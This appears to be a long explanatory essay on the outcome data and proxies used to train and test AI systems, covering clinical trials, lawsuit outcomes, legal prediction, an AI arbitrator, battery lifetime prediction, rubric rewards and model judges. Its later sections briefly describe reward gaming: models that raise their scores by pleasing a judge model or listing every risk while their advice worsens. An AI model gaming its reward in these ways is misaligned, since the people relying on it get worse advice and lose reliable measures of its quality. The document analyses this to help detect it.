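The first engineered immune cells killed tumour cells in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. To find out why, researchers ran small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, and took many measurements. They counted the engineered cells' DNA in blood samples and found that the cells entered the body but their numbers soon fell. Other tests showed that the cells could still recognise and kill cancer. This suggested that they lacked a second signal that immune cells need to stay active. In a study published in 2011, cells that included the signal multiplied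 more than a thousandfold in patients and lasted for months. In the trial behind the first approved version, 82% of treated patients went into complete remission.

Such trials are expensive for their size. In the United States and Europe, early CAR-T studies often have to make the cells in facilities that meet the standards for mass-produced medicines, which can cost millions of dollars for a handful of patients. Australia allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials, under supervision. Researchers who run these studies also told Teslo that hospital bureaucracy had worsened in recent years.

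Some critics say that making trials easier would treat biotechnology like a casino, exposing more patients to drugs that might harm them. They would rather companies designed better drugs before testing them. Teslo replies that the critics assume each drug has a fixed chance of success, whereas results from one trial can improve the next version. The experience with CAR-T supports her argument, because laboratory work alone had not shown how the cells would behave in patients.

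But CAR-T is an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and it still took nearly two decades. It was also unusually easy to measure because the drug consisted of living cells, which researchers could count in a blood sample. Deep Phenotype notes that researchers rarely measure how much of a drug reaches the diseased tissue, although that amount may explain why some drugs fail. For a brain disease, measuring this might require samples that few patients would agree to give.

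Extra measurements also don't make up for a lack of patients. If researchers take 1,000 measurements from ten people and compare those who improved with those who didn't, about 50 of the measurements will differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The CAR-T researchers largely avoided this problem because they were testing particular explanations for the failure. To train a model on early trials, a developer would need to combine many of them, which works only if they measure the same things in the same way. The hospitals would have to do the extra work, and Applied Clinical Trials lists expanding data requirements among the pressures already straining their staff.

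## Collecting results from court cases and other professional work

Court records of how lawsuits end provide only limited outcome data. Most lawsuits end without a judge or jury deciding who was right, and the parties usually keep the terms of a settlement private. Even a clear win is weak evidence of how good the winner's lawyer was.

### How a civil claim ends

Suppose a roofing contractor sues a customer for $100,000 in a US federal court. The contractor files a complaint, and the customer files an answer or asks the judge to dismiss the case. The two sides then exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. Either side can ask the judge to decide the case without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. The two sides can settle at any stage. If they don't, and the judge doesn't end the case earlier, it goes to trial, and the loser can appeal.

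Very few cases get that far. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts* gives these figures for civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025:

| When the case ended | Cases | Share | Median time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any court action | 52,285 | 14.7% | 5.1 months |
| After court action, before the pretrial stage | 276,057 | 77.7% | 18.8 months |
| During or after the pretrial stage | 25,439 | 7.2% | 15.9 months |
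| At trial | 1,462 | 0.4% | 30.7 months |
| All cases | 355,243 | 100% | 15.6 months |

Northern Florida distorts the totals because it closed 148,428 cases with a median time of 47.7 months. Most were probably claims against the manufacturer 3M over military earplugs. Without that district, 0.7% of cases ended at trial. In ten of the twelve circuits (regional groups of courts), the median time for all cases was between 5.7 and 9.4 months, so a typical lawsuit ends much sooner than a typical drug trial. A contractor who insists on a jury waits longer. U.S. Courts' *Table T-3. U.S. District Courts* gives a median of 37 months from filing to the start of a jury trial, and an appeal can easily add another year.

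In England and Wales, the median wait for a trial between April and June 2026 was 41 weeks for small claims and 55.9 weeks for larger ones, according to the Law Gazette. The mean waits were 48.5 and 69.1 weeks (Legal Futures, *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*), longer than the medians because a few cases take a very long time. The courts issued 368,000 judgments in those three months, but 94% were default judgments, which a claimant can get when the defendant doesn't respond. If a model were trained on all of these judgments, about 346,000 of its examples would be results that no defence had influenced.

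### What the records contain and what they cost

Most filings in American federal courts are public. PACER, the courts' online records system, charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of ordinary lawsuits, used 835,190 documents from 102,721 federal and state cases, obtained through commercial providers. At PACER's prices, that many documents would cost about $835,000 if they averaged ten pages each, and at most about $2.5 million. That is $8 to $24 per lawsuit, compared with about $132,500 per participant in the HEALEY drug trial. Some other countries publish their decisions for free. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) describes a collection of 165 million decisions from 20 jurisdictions, four fifths of them from Ukraine.

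The records a developer can't buy matter more than the ones it can. Judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets or details about children. Settlement agreements are private contracts that the parties seldom need to file, and private arbitrators' decisions usually stay confidential. A lawyer's advice to a client is privileged, so the public record rarely shows what the lawyer recommended. In Britain, researchers have little access even to the forms that open an employment tribunal case.

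The recorded result can also be wrong. Lera and colleagues note that courts' own codes for how a case ended are often inaccurate, so they had a language model read the filings instead. They classified 44% of cases as losses for the plaintiff (the side that sues), 22% as wins and 34% as settlements. But they counted a case as settled only if the record identified it as a settlement, and they counted dismissals as losses. If the contractor accepted $40,000 and the court file showed only a dismissal, they could have counted the case as a loss. An earlier study they cite put the settlement rate at about two thirds in two federal districts.

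### Why tried cases are unusual

Whether a case settles depends on what each side expects from a trial. Suppose a trial would cost the contractor and the customer $15,000 each. If both think the contractor has a 30% chance of winning the $100,000, he expects to gain $15,000 from a trial and the customer expects to lose $45,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both. But if the contractor thinks his chance is 70%, he will want at least $55,000, and the customer will still offer no more than $45,000. In this simple model, a case goes to trial when:

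(*p* − *q*) × *J* > *C*

Here *p* and *q* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *J* is the amount at stake and *C* is the combined cost of a trial. In the example, 0.4 × $100,000 is $40,000, which is more than $30,000.

Priest and Klein (1982), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that such disagreements arise mostly in close cases. If the contractor has a signed contract and photographs of a finished roof, a small misjudgement of the evidence hardly changes either side's estimate. If the contract is ambiguous, the same misjudgement could move an estimate from 30% to 70%. So the cases that reach trial are disproportionately close ones, as in these invented figures:

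| Kind of claim | Disputes | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Go to trial | Plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7,000 | 10% | 70 | 7 |
| Close | 2,000 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Strong | 1,000 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 26% | 280 | 116 (41%) |

Plaintiffs would win 26% of these disputes if every one went to trial, but they win 41% of actual trials. If a new law favoured plaintiffs, so that 7,000 claims were strong and only 1,000 were weak, plaintiffs' chance of winning across all disputes would rise from 26% to 74%, but their win rate at trial would rise only from 41% to 59%. A model trained on verdicts would greatly underestimate the law's effect.

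Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials, but this prediction has less support. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review by Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, concludes that nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence, support the basic claim that litigated cases are not a random sample. Most other models do not support the 50% prediction. Gelbach (2016) explains that Steven Shavell replied to Priest and Klein with a simple model in which any win rate at trial is possible. The rate can differ from 50% when one side knows more than the other. For example, if the customer knows whether the roof leaks, customers with sound roofs will settle and customers with leaking ones will insist on a trial, so contractors will lose most trials.

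Recent tests of Priest and Klein's theory have mixed results. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on 15 years of US Supreme Court records and used its forecasts to estimate how close each case was before the decision. Most of the estimated chances of reversal were a little above 50%, as the theory predicts. But the Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, so this is weak evidence about ordinary disputes. In the ordinary cases that Lera and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. That share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the most uncertain forecasts. The fall fits the theory, but many clear cases also ended in court, perhaps because defendants defaulted or judges dismissed weak claims. Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers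 measured uncertainty.

A developer therefore can't correct for the bias in verdicts with a standard formula, because the direction of the bias depends on who knows what, and the court file often doesn't record that.

### How the bail study handled missing outcomes

Researchers can sometimes make a fair comparison despite missing outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues studied New York City judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. The main outcome was whether a released defendant missed a court date. Defendants in jail had no chance to miss one, so this outcome existed only for those the judges released, a problem known as selective labels.

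The researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although the judges see similar defendants because the courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants (the figures are invented):

1. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss a court date.
2. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss one.
3. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and picks the riskiest 100 to jail.
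4. If 60 of those 100 had missed a court date, the algorithm's 800 releases would include 90 missed dates, against the strict judge's 110.

This comparison doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because the lenient judge had released everyone the algorithm considered. But it can only test jailing more people. To estimate the effect of also releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that they would behave like similar defendants who were released. In that simulation, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates.

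The method would be harder to apply to the contractor's claim. Many courts also assign civil cases to judges at random, but the parties decide whether to settle. A missed court date is also a yes-or-no outcome that the court records within months, while a settlement might be good or bad depending on undisclosed terms.

### What a result shows about the advice

Suppose the contractor has a 50% chance of winning and would spend $15,000 on a trial. On average, a trial is worth $35,000 to him, so his lawyer advises him to accept an offer of $40,000. He refuses, wins, and keeps $85,000 after costs. The case is recorded as a win, but the advice to settle was still sound. He might have lost with a different judge or a better opposing lawyer. He might also have had good reasons to settle for less, such as keeping the customer's future business.

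A large number of cases could average out this luck. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, it would take about 1,560 cases per group, or 3,120 in all, to detect that better advice raises the win rate at trial from 50% to 55%. That is more civil trials than American federal courts hold in two years, and it assumes that the advice is assigned at random. In practice, a client with a difficult case may hire a better lawyer, so the better lawyer can have the lower win rate.

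If a lawyer drafts the roofing contract so clearly that nobody ever disputes it, no court will record her success.

### Predicting judgments

Predicting a judgment from the facts on file is a more limited task than giving good advice, which requires comparing what would happen if the client settled now, found another witness or dropped part of the claim. A model can learn that contractors without signed contracts usually lose but still not learn what a contractor in that position should do.

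Even prediction is hard to test, because most studies use judgments written after the case was decided, and their wording can reveal the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both of which a language model had extracted from the judgment. The best models scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other results, while legal experts with the same information scored about 0.51. But human reviewers found wording that revealed the result in about a quarter of the test claims. A model given only 200 three-word phrases suspected of revealing the result, such as "claimant failed to", still scored 0.56.

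When Watson and colleagues removed those phrases and retrained the model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that judgments still contain a useful signal after cleaning, but the list of phrases was unreliable. A language model had compiled it, and a law professor who checked 30 phrases agreed with only 53% of its labels. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", could simply describe an employee's claim. The cleaned text probably still contained other hints, and a judge had chosen which facts to include.

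The facts of a case may also be weak predictors of its outcome in other courts. Ovcharov, who works for a legal technology company, gave seven models the facts of French cases, mostly from the country's highest civil and criminal court, with the ruling removed. The models chose the right outcome 30–41% of the time, while always choosing the most common outcome would have been right 32% of the time.

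A language model may also have memorised the case from its training data. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, reports that in early experiments models had memorised cases, especially well-known ones. Telling a model to pretend the date is earlier doesn't reliably help. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that was given this instruction and made a perfect forecast of 0% for an American appeal. All five claims in its reasoning described the court's actual decision, including the date. A method that checked sources and blocked later records changed the forecast to 15%. On average, such leakage was lower for legal cases than for the study's other tasks, because most forecasts relied on older precedents, but it could be extreme in a single case.

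The surest way to avoid leakage is to forecast cases that courts haven't yet decided. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 with the results of every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025–26 term. The models were surprisingly accurate on some points, but much of their accuracy about individual justices came from relying on the justices' usual alignments. They predicted ideological splits too often, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

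Stiglitz's specialised model did better on the previous term, predicting 82% of cases correctly, against 76% for a crowd of human forecasters. The crowd was better at predicting individual votes, by 80% to 74%. The model also used transcripts of oral arguments, which come too late to help someone decide whether to bring a case. One term contains only a few dozen cases, so the model's six-point lead in predicting them could easily be due to chance.

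Lera and colleagues provide the best evidence for ordinary lawsuits. At each filing, their model predicted a win, a loss or a settlement using only the documents filed up to that point. They tested it on cases later than those in its training data. It was right for 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95–97% of the time, but this happened for only about one filing in 20. These few forecasts could be valuable, because lawyers' confidence in their own forecasts often doesn't match how often they are right, and a client who is almost certain to lose should probably settle early.

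Adding the text of the filings, similar past cases and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy only from 58% to 61%, with no gain in the hardest cases. Among cases of the same length, forecasts also didn't become more certain as the case went on. Either the law leaves some results open, or those results depend on information that only the parties have, and Lera and colleagues' data can't show which. If the first explanation is right, more court records won't help much, but if the second is right, the parties' private files might.

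### The AI arbitrator

Some institutions can train AI on private files they already hold. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs private hearings in which an arbitrator, rather than a court, decides a dispute. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and refined it with help from experts.

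If the contractor and the customer both agreed to use the system, they would submit their claims and evidence and check its summary of them. The system would then analyse the evidence, apply the law and draft an award. A human arbitrator would review the draft, change it if necessary and issue the final decision. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports that in early testing, disputes ended 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These are the AAA's own figures, and they don't measure whether the draft awards were right.

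Past awards are unusually good training data for this task. An award is an imperfect measure of a lawyer's advice, but it is a direct example of what an arbitrator produces, and it comes with written reasons. The AAA can therefore use past awards as demonstrations without waiting for later results. But the system can also learn arbitrators' mistakes, just as one trained on prescriptions can learn doctors' mistakes.

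New cases could provide more training data, because the AAA can record every change a human arbitrator makes to a draft. However, an arbitrator who starts from a draft may accept conclusions she wouldn't have reached alone. The AAA could measure this by having some arbitrators decide the same disputes without seeing the draft. The AAA plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims. A rival without a similar archive would have to rely on public judgments or persuade another arbitration body to share its awards.

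### Management consulting

Management consulting has no clear measure of success comparable to the award in a court case. Suppose a firm advises a retailer to close a fifth of its shops, and profits rise the following year. Profits may have risen because the economy improved, or the retailer may have followed only half of the advice. The manager who hired the consultants also has a reason to call the project a success even if it failed.

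In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect of consulting by arranging it free for randomly chosen textile plants in India and comparing them with other plants. The advice raised productivity by 17% in the first year. But the experiment covered only about 20 plants, and the researchers could measure the effect because a textile plant can count its defects, stock and output every week. A company that seeks advice on whether to buy a competitor makes that decision once, and nobody can observe how it would have done had it decided otherwise.

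## Replacing a late outcome with an earlier signal

When an outcome takes too long or costs too much to measure, a developer can train or test an AI system on a proxy, an earlier or cheaper signal used in its place. A hospital might measure a patient's blood pressure after a month instead of waiting a year to see whether she has a stroke. This allows many more rounds of learning in the same time, but a system that gets better on the proxy doesn't always get better on the outcome.

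The table lists five kinds of proxy, starting with the closest to the real outcome. The entries for cost and speed are rough judgements.

| Proxy | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early measurement, such as blood pressure | One visit or test per case | Days to months | The treatment changes the measurement but not the outcome |
| Statistical index of several measurements | Several tests per case, plus old records that include the outcome | Months | The treatment works in a way that the index misses, or the old records describe different people |
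| Simulator | High to build, low to run | Seconds to days | The builders left out something that matters |
| Expert's rubric | Hours of expert time per question | Days to write, seconds to apply | Answers meet the criteria without being good |
| Model acting as judge | Very low | Seconds | The judge overrates some kinds of answer |

### Why correlation is not enough

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, using suppression as a proxy for a lower risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs had died (63 of 755), compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo (26 of 743).

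Extra beats did correlate with death, but they were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs could also cause dangerous heart rhythms that a count of extra beats didn't capture.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the proxy and *Y* the outcome, a valid proxy satisfies:

*P*(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = *P*(*Y* | *S*)

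Once a doctor knows a patient's proxy measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should tell her nothing more about the outcome. The proxy failed this test for the heart drugs because a patient with few extra heartbeats was in more danger if a drug had suppressed them. A proxy can also pass this test for one treatment and fail it for another. Two drugs may lower blood pressure equally, but if only one damages the kidneys, patients with the same reading face different risks.

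### The surrogate index

A single measurement seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment and what the early measurements were. The second is a set of older records that contain the same measurements and the late outcome, but needn't say who was treated. The method has three steps:

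1. Use the older records to estimate the average late outcome for people with given early measurements *s* and background *x*. This is the index: *μ*(*s*, *x*) = *E*[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

Suppose a hospital's old records show that a 10-point drop in blood pressure goes with 1.5 percentage points fewer strokes and heart attacks a year, and a certain drop in cholesterol with 0.5 points fewer (the figures are invented). If a new drug produces both drops, the index predicts a reduction of 2 points, say from 10% to 8%. The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold:

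- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded influences both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements, which is Prentice's condition. If the drug also adds 1 point of risk by damaging the kidneys, the true reduction is 1 point instead of 2.
- Comparability: people with the same early measurements and background have the same average outcomes in both sets of data. Records from before a major improvement in stroke prevention would break this assumption.

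Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside that followed 5,445 people for nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to estimate them from the early results, using an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other places. They compared this estimate with a simpler one, made by assuming that the average early effect would last.

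| Data used | Simple estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| True effect over 9 years | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The simple estimate was much too high after 18 months because the programme's effect later faded. The index came close to the true effect seven and a half years before the study ended. It was also more precise, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

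But the researchers knew 18 months was long enough only because they had all nine years of results. Someone who had stopped after three months would have underestimated the effect by more than 80%. Researchers can't test surrogacy with the method's two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Without assuming surrogacy, the 18-month data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. When Athey and colleagues checked the assumptions against the data they had set aside, surrogacy looked reasonable at 18 months, but Riverside differed slightly from the other places in a way that violates the comparability assumption.

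They suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The library would help someone evaluating another job-training programme, but it would help less with the first drug of a new type, because no earlier study could show that an index captures what the drug does.

### Predicting how long a battery will last

Proxies have worked unusually well in battery research. Researchers agree on the outcome to predict, which is the number of charges before a battery's capacity falls to a set level, and they can check their predictions by running a sample of batteries to failure.

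A battery's capacity in its first cycles is a poor guide to how long it will last. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and Jin, 2019) covers 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charge-discharge cycles. After 100 cycles, the typical cell's capacity had slightly increased. A model that instead used changes in each cell's discharge voltage curve over those 100 cycles predicted lifetimes with an average error of 9.1%. Using only the first five cycles, it sorted cells into short-lived and long-lived groups and misclassified 4.9% of them.

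In 2020, Attia led a project that used such predictions to find a way of charging batteries quickly without wearing them out. The project tested 48 cells at once, and the model predicted each cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles. A Bayesian optimisation program then used the predictions to choose the next batch of charging schedules. According to Stanford, this method evaluated 224 schedules in 16 days, which would normally take 560 days.

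Attia et al. (2021) note that 100 cycles were about 12% of an average cell's life in the earlier study. At that rate, early prediction alone would have reduced 560 days to about 67, and choosing the experiments well reduced the time by a further factor of four, to 16 days. The 16 days exclude the time researchers had spent running 41 cells to failure to produce the training data.

A model trained on existing batteries may not work on a new design. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their system only on public records of small cylindrical cells, then tested it on 123 much larger cells of eight types from a manufacturer. They used a physical model of the battery to convert data from the first 50 cycles into quantities that mean the same thing in both kinds of cell, such as how fast lithium moves through the electrodes. The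 system predicted the average lifetimes of 37 groups of cells with an error of 7.2%, using early data from only about half of the cells. The researchers estimate that this would cut the evaluation from 1,333 days to 33 and use 95% less energy.

The system used early data from 26 groups of cells and predicted the other 11 groups without such data. The average percentage error was similar, 7.1% and 7.4%, but a measure that gives more weight to large errors rose from 56 cycles to 142. The predictions for the 11 groups relied only on how the cells would be charged and discharged, and the system already had early data from other cells of the same types. The experiment therefore supports skipping some tests of a known design under new conditions, but it gives little evidence about designs that nobody has built.

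Zhang and colleagues also counted a battery as finished once it fell to 90% of its original capacity. The usual limit is 80%, according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025). Most of the manufacturer's cells lost capacity faster as they aged, so the time to reach 90% is only a proxy for the time to reach 80%.

Later work has further reduced the number of cycles needed for some batteries. In *Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026), a model used nine cycles of data from an iron-chromium flow battery, which stores energy in liquids, to forecast its later charging curves with an error of about 0.7%. This isn't comparable with a 7% error in predicted lifetime, because a battery's voltage stays within a narrow range and even a crude forecast of it can have a small percentage error.

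### Simulators

A developer can use a simulator to get results without making anything. Jack Hidary, chief executive of SandboxAQ, argues for this approach in *We're running low on data to train AI*. He considers fleets of laboratory robots too expensive, and expects models based on the equations of physics and chemistry to test thousands of drug candidates at once before any laboratory work begins. His company sells such models, and the article doesn't report how often their predictions are right.

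Simulators are most trustworthy where scientists know the governing equations and can solve them accurately. Engineers can simulate the stress on a steel beam well, but a simulated patient is much less reliable because nobody can program in a side effect that hasn't been discovered. Running the simulation more times would make its answer more precise but wouldn't correct the omission.

Even in chemistry, a calculation can leave out practical information, such as how to make a compound that it predicts is stable. Some of the database compounds that researchers failed to make in the experiments described earlier might form with a different recipe.

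A developer can use calculations to narrow the search, then correct them with results from real tests. Dailing describes a University of Chicago project that used a model to search a million possible battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge, starting from only 58 data points. The researchers tested the model's suggestions in real batteries and fed the results back into the model. They found four new solvents that rivalled the best existing ones.

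### What experts' criteria and grading cost

When there is no early measurement or simulator for a written answer, such as medical advice, developers ask experts what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench test, for example, uses 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by doctors. An answer might gain points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose.

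If each criterion took a doctor ten minutes to write and check, at an assumed $100 an hour, the set would cost about $800,000, or $160 per conversation. This is a one-off cost, because a language model can then apply the criteria to any number of answers.

OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on work from 44 occupations, shows how much expert grading costs. Professionals supply tasks from their own work, which take about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compare a model's finished product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. At an assumed $50 an hour, one comparison for each of the 220 publicly released tasks would cost at least $11,000, which is affordable for a test. But it would be too expensive as a training reward, because grading the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training this way would cost at least $265 million.

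OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). The gap is small partly because the experts often disagreed.

Neither HealthBench nor GDPval measures later outcomes, such as whether a user called an ambulance or survived, or whether a client who received a report made a better decision.

### Training on rubrics

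Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used criteria like HealthBench's to train a model as well as test it. To save money, they had a language model write most of the rubrics. The procedure was:

1. A strong language model read a question and a reference answer, and wrote a list of criteria. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training, which had about 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to the question.
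3. A separate language model scored each answer against the rubric.
4. The algorithm made the answers with above-average scores more likely, by the same method that trained R1-Zero.

The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In one, the judge gave a yes or no for each criterion, and the program calculated a weighted share:

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. In the other method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall.

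One of the training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can be harmful. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that applied the formula correctly and used the patient's data, but recommended all 780 units, could still score (1.0 + 0.7) ÷ 5.3 = 0.32, even though following it might harm the patient.

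The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall marks without a rubric, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative improvements. A smaller experiment, which trained models on one part of HealthBench and tested them on another, gives the actual scores:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
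| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written by a model was about as useful as one written by doctors, provided the model had a good answer to work from. Using models could make rubrics much cheaper, though someone still has to supply the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, also cites work in which combining rubric scores with automatic correctness checks did better than either alone.

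These gains are weaker evidence of better medical advice than they seem. In the main comparison, the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers during training and in the final test. A trained model could therefore have improved its score by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly. In a further experiment, removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model is poor at predicting which mistakes matter most, which is a serious weakness in medicine.

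### A model as judge

If each question has a short reference answer, a judge doesn't need a rubric. It only has to decide whether an attempt means the same thing. Computer scientists call such a judge a generative verifier. In the work on examination questions described earlier, Su and colleagues had theirs output 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and used its confidence as the reward:

*r* = *P*(1) ÷ [*P*(0) + *P*(1)]

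If the verifier gives a 72% probability to 1 and 18% to 0, the reward is 0.8. An answer that is nearly right can then earn partial credit.

The verifier worked much better than exact matching. Increasing the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000 raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. Exact matching can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, so more training may have taught the model more of these errors.

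Training a model with a poor judge can leave it less accurate than it was before. In an experiment by Su and colleagues, a model started at 15.0% accuracy. After training with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, its accuracy fell to 10.9% under one training algorithm and 0.3% under another. They explain that small judges can give correct answers too little credit. A judge of the same size worked well after they trained it on 160,000 verdicts from a larger model.

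Large models agreed closely with human graders on whether an answer matched the reference, but the reference answers for the examination questions were only about four words long. Comparison with a reference is a less reliable way to judge a treatment plan, which can differ from an expert's in many ways and still be as good, or match it in nearly every detail and contain one fatal mistake.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no judge for long answers such as mathematical proofs. The method favours reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. It matched automatic checking on ordinary mathematics problems and did better on data that included proofs, where automatic checks can use only some of the examples.

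Rubrics, verifiers and Tang's method all reward agreement with experts or a reference answer, and none measures consequences. A rubric written by cardiologists in 1985 would probably have rewarded a model for prescribing drugs to suppress extra heartbeats.

### How optimisation weakens a proxy

A proxy that is good enough to describe ordinary cases may not be good enough to optimise. One reason is that the case with the highest score has usually also been lucky. Suppose the true lifetimes of 224 charging schedules have a standard deviation of 100 cycles, and the prediction errors have one of 75. If both follow a bell curve and the errors are independent of the lifetimes, then:

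expected real gain = apparent gain × σ²(outcome) ÷ [σ²(outcome) + σ²(error)]

The fraction is 10,000 ÷ 15,625, or 64%. Of the 224 schedules, the one with the best proxy score will look about 350 cycles better than average but will actually be about 220 better. Choosing by the proxy is still much better than choosing at random.

Training can do more damage than this because it changes the answers being scored. Doctors' answers that mention more risks may be better on average, because careful doctors mention more risks. But a model rewarded for mentioning risks can learn to list every risk in every answer without taking any more care over the dose. Its score keeps rising while its advice gets harder to use. The link between mentioning risks and quality depended on how doctors write, and it no longer holds for the trained model.

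DeepSeek's judge of helpfulness, described earlier, failed in the same way. The developers noticed because they also tested the model on programming problems, where answers are easy to check independently. In a hospital, the equivalent check would be patients' outcomes, and a similar decline could go unnoticed for a year or more.

### Checking a proxy against real outcomes

A developer can catch the problem by continuing to collect some real outcomes:

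1. Hold some real outcomes back. Nobody should use them to build the proxy or adjust the system.
2. Decide in advance how large a gap between the proxy and the outcome would be unacceptable.
3. At regular intervals, collect real outcomes for the system's latest choices. Old outcomes may not cover the new kinds of choice that training has produced.
4. Compare the gain that the proxy predicted with the real one.
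5. If the proxy keeps improving and the outcome doesn't, stop. Return to the last version for which the two agreed, and rebuild the proxy with the new outcomes.

For a battery maker, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version | Predicted lifetime (cycles) | Measured lifetime (cycles) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 880 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 90 |
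| 4 | 1,200 | 990 | 210 |

If the maker had set a limit of 100 cycles, it would stop at version 4 and go back to version 3. The small fall in measured lifetime could be chance, but the predicted gain of 100 cycles clearly hasn't appeared. The maker also needs fresh outcomes for each check, because if it keeps choosing the version that does best on the same held-back batteries, their results become another proxy.

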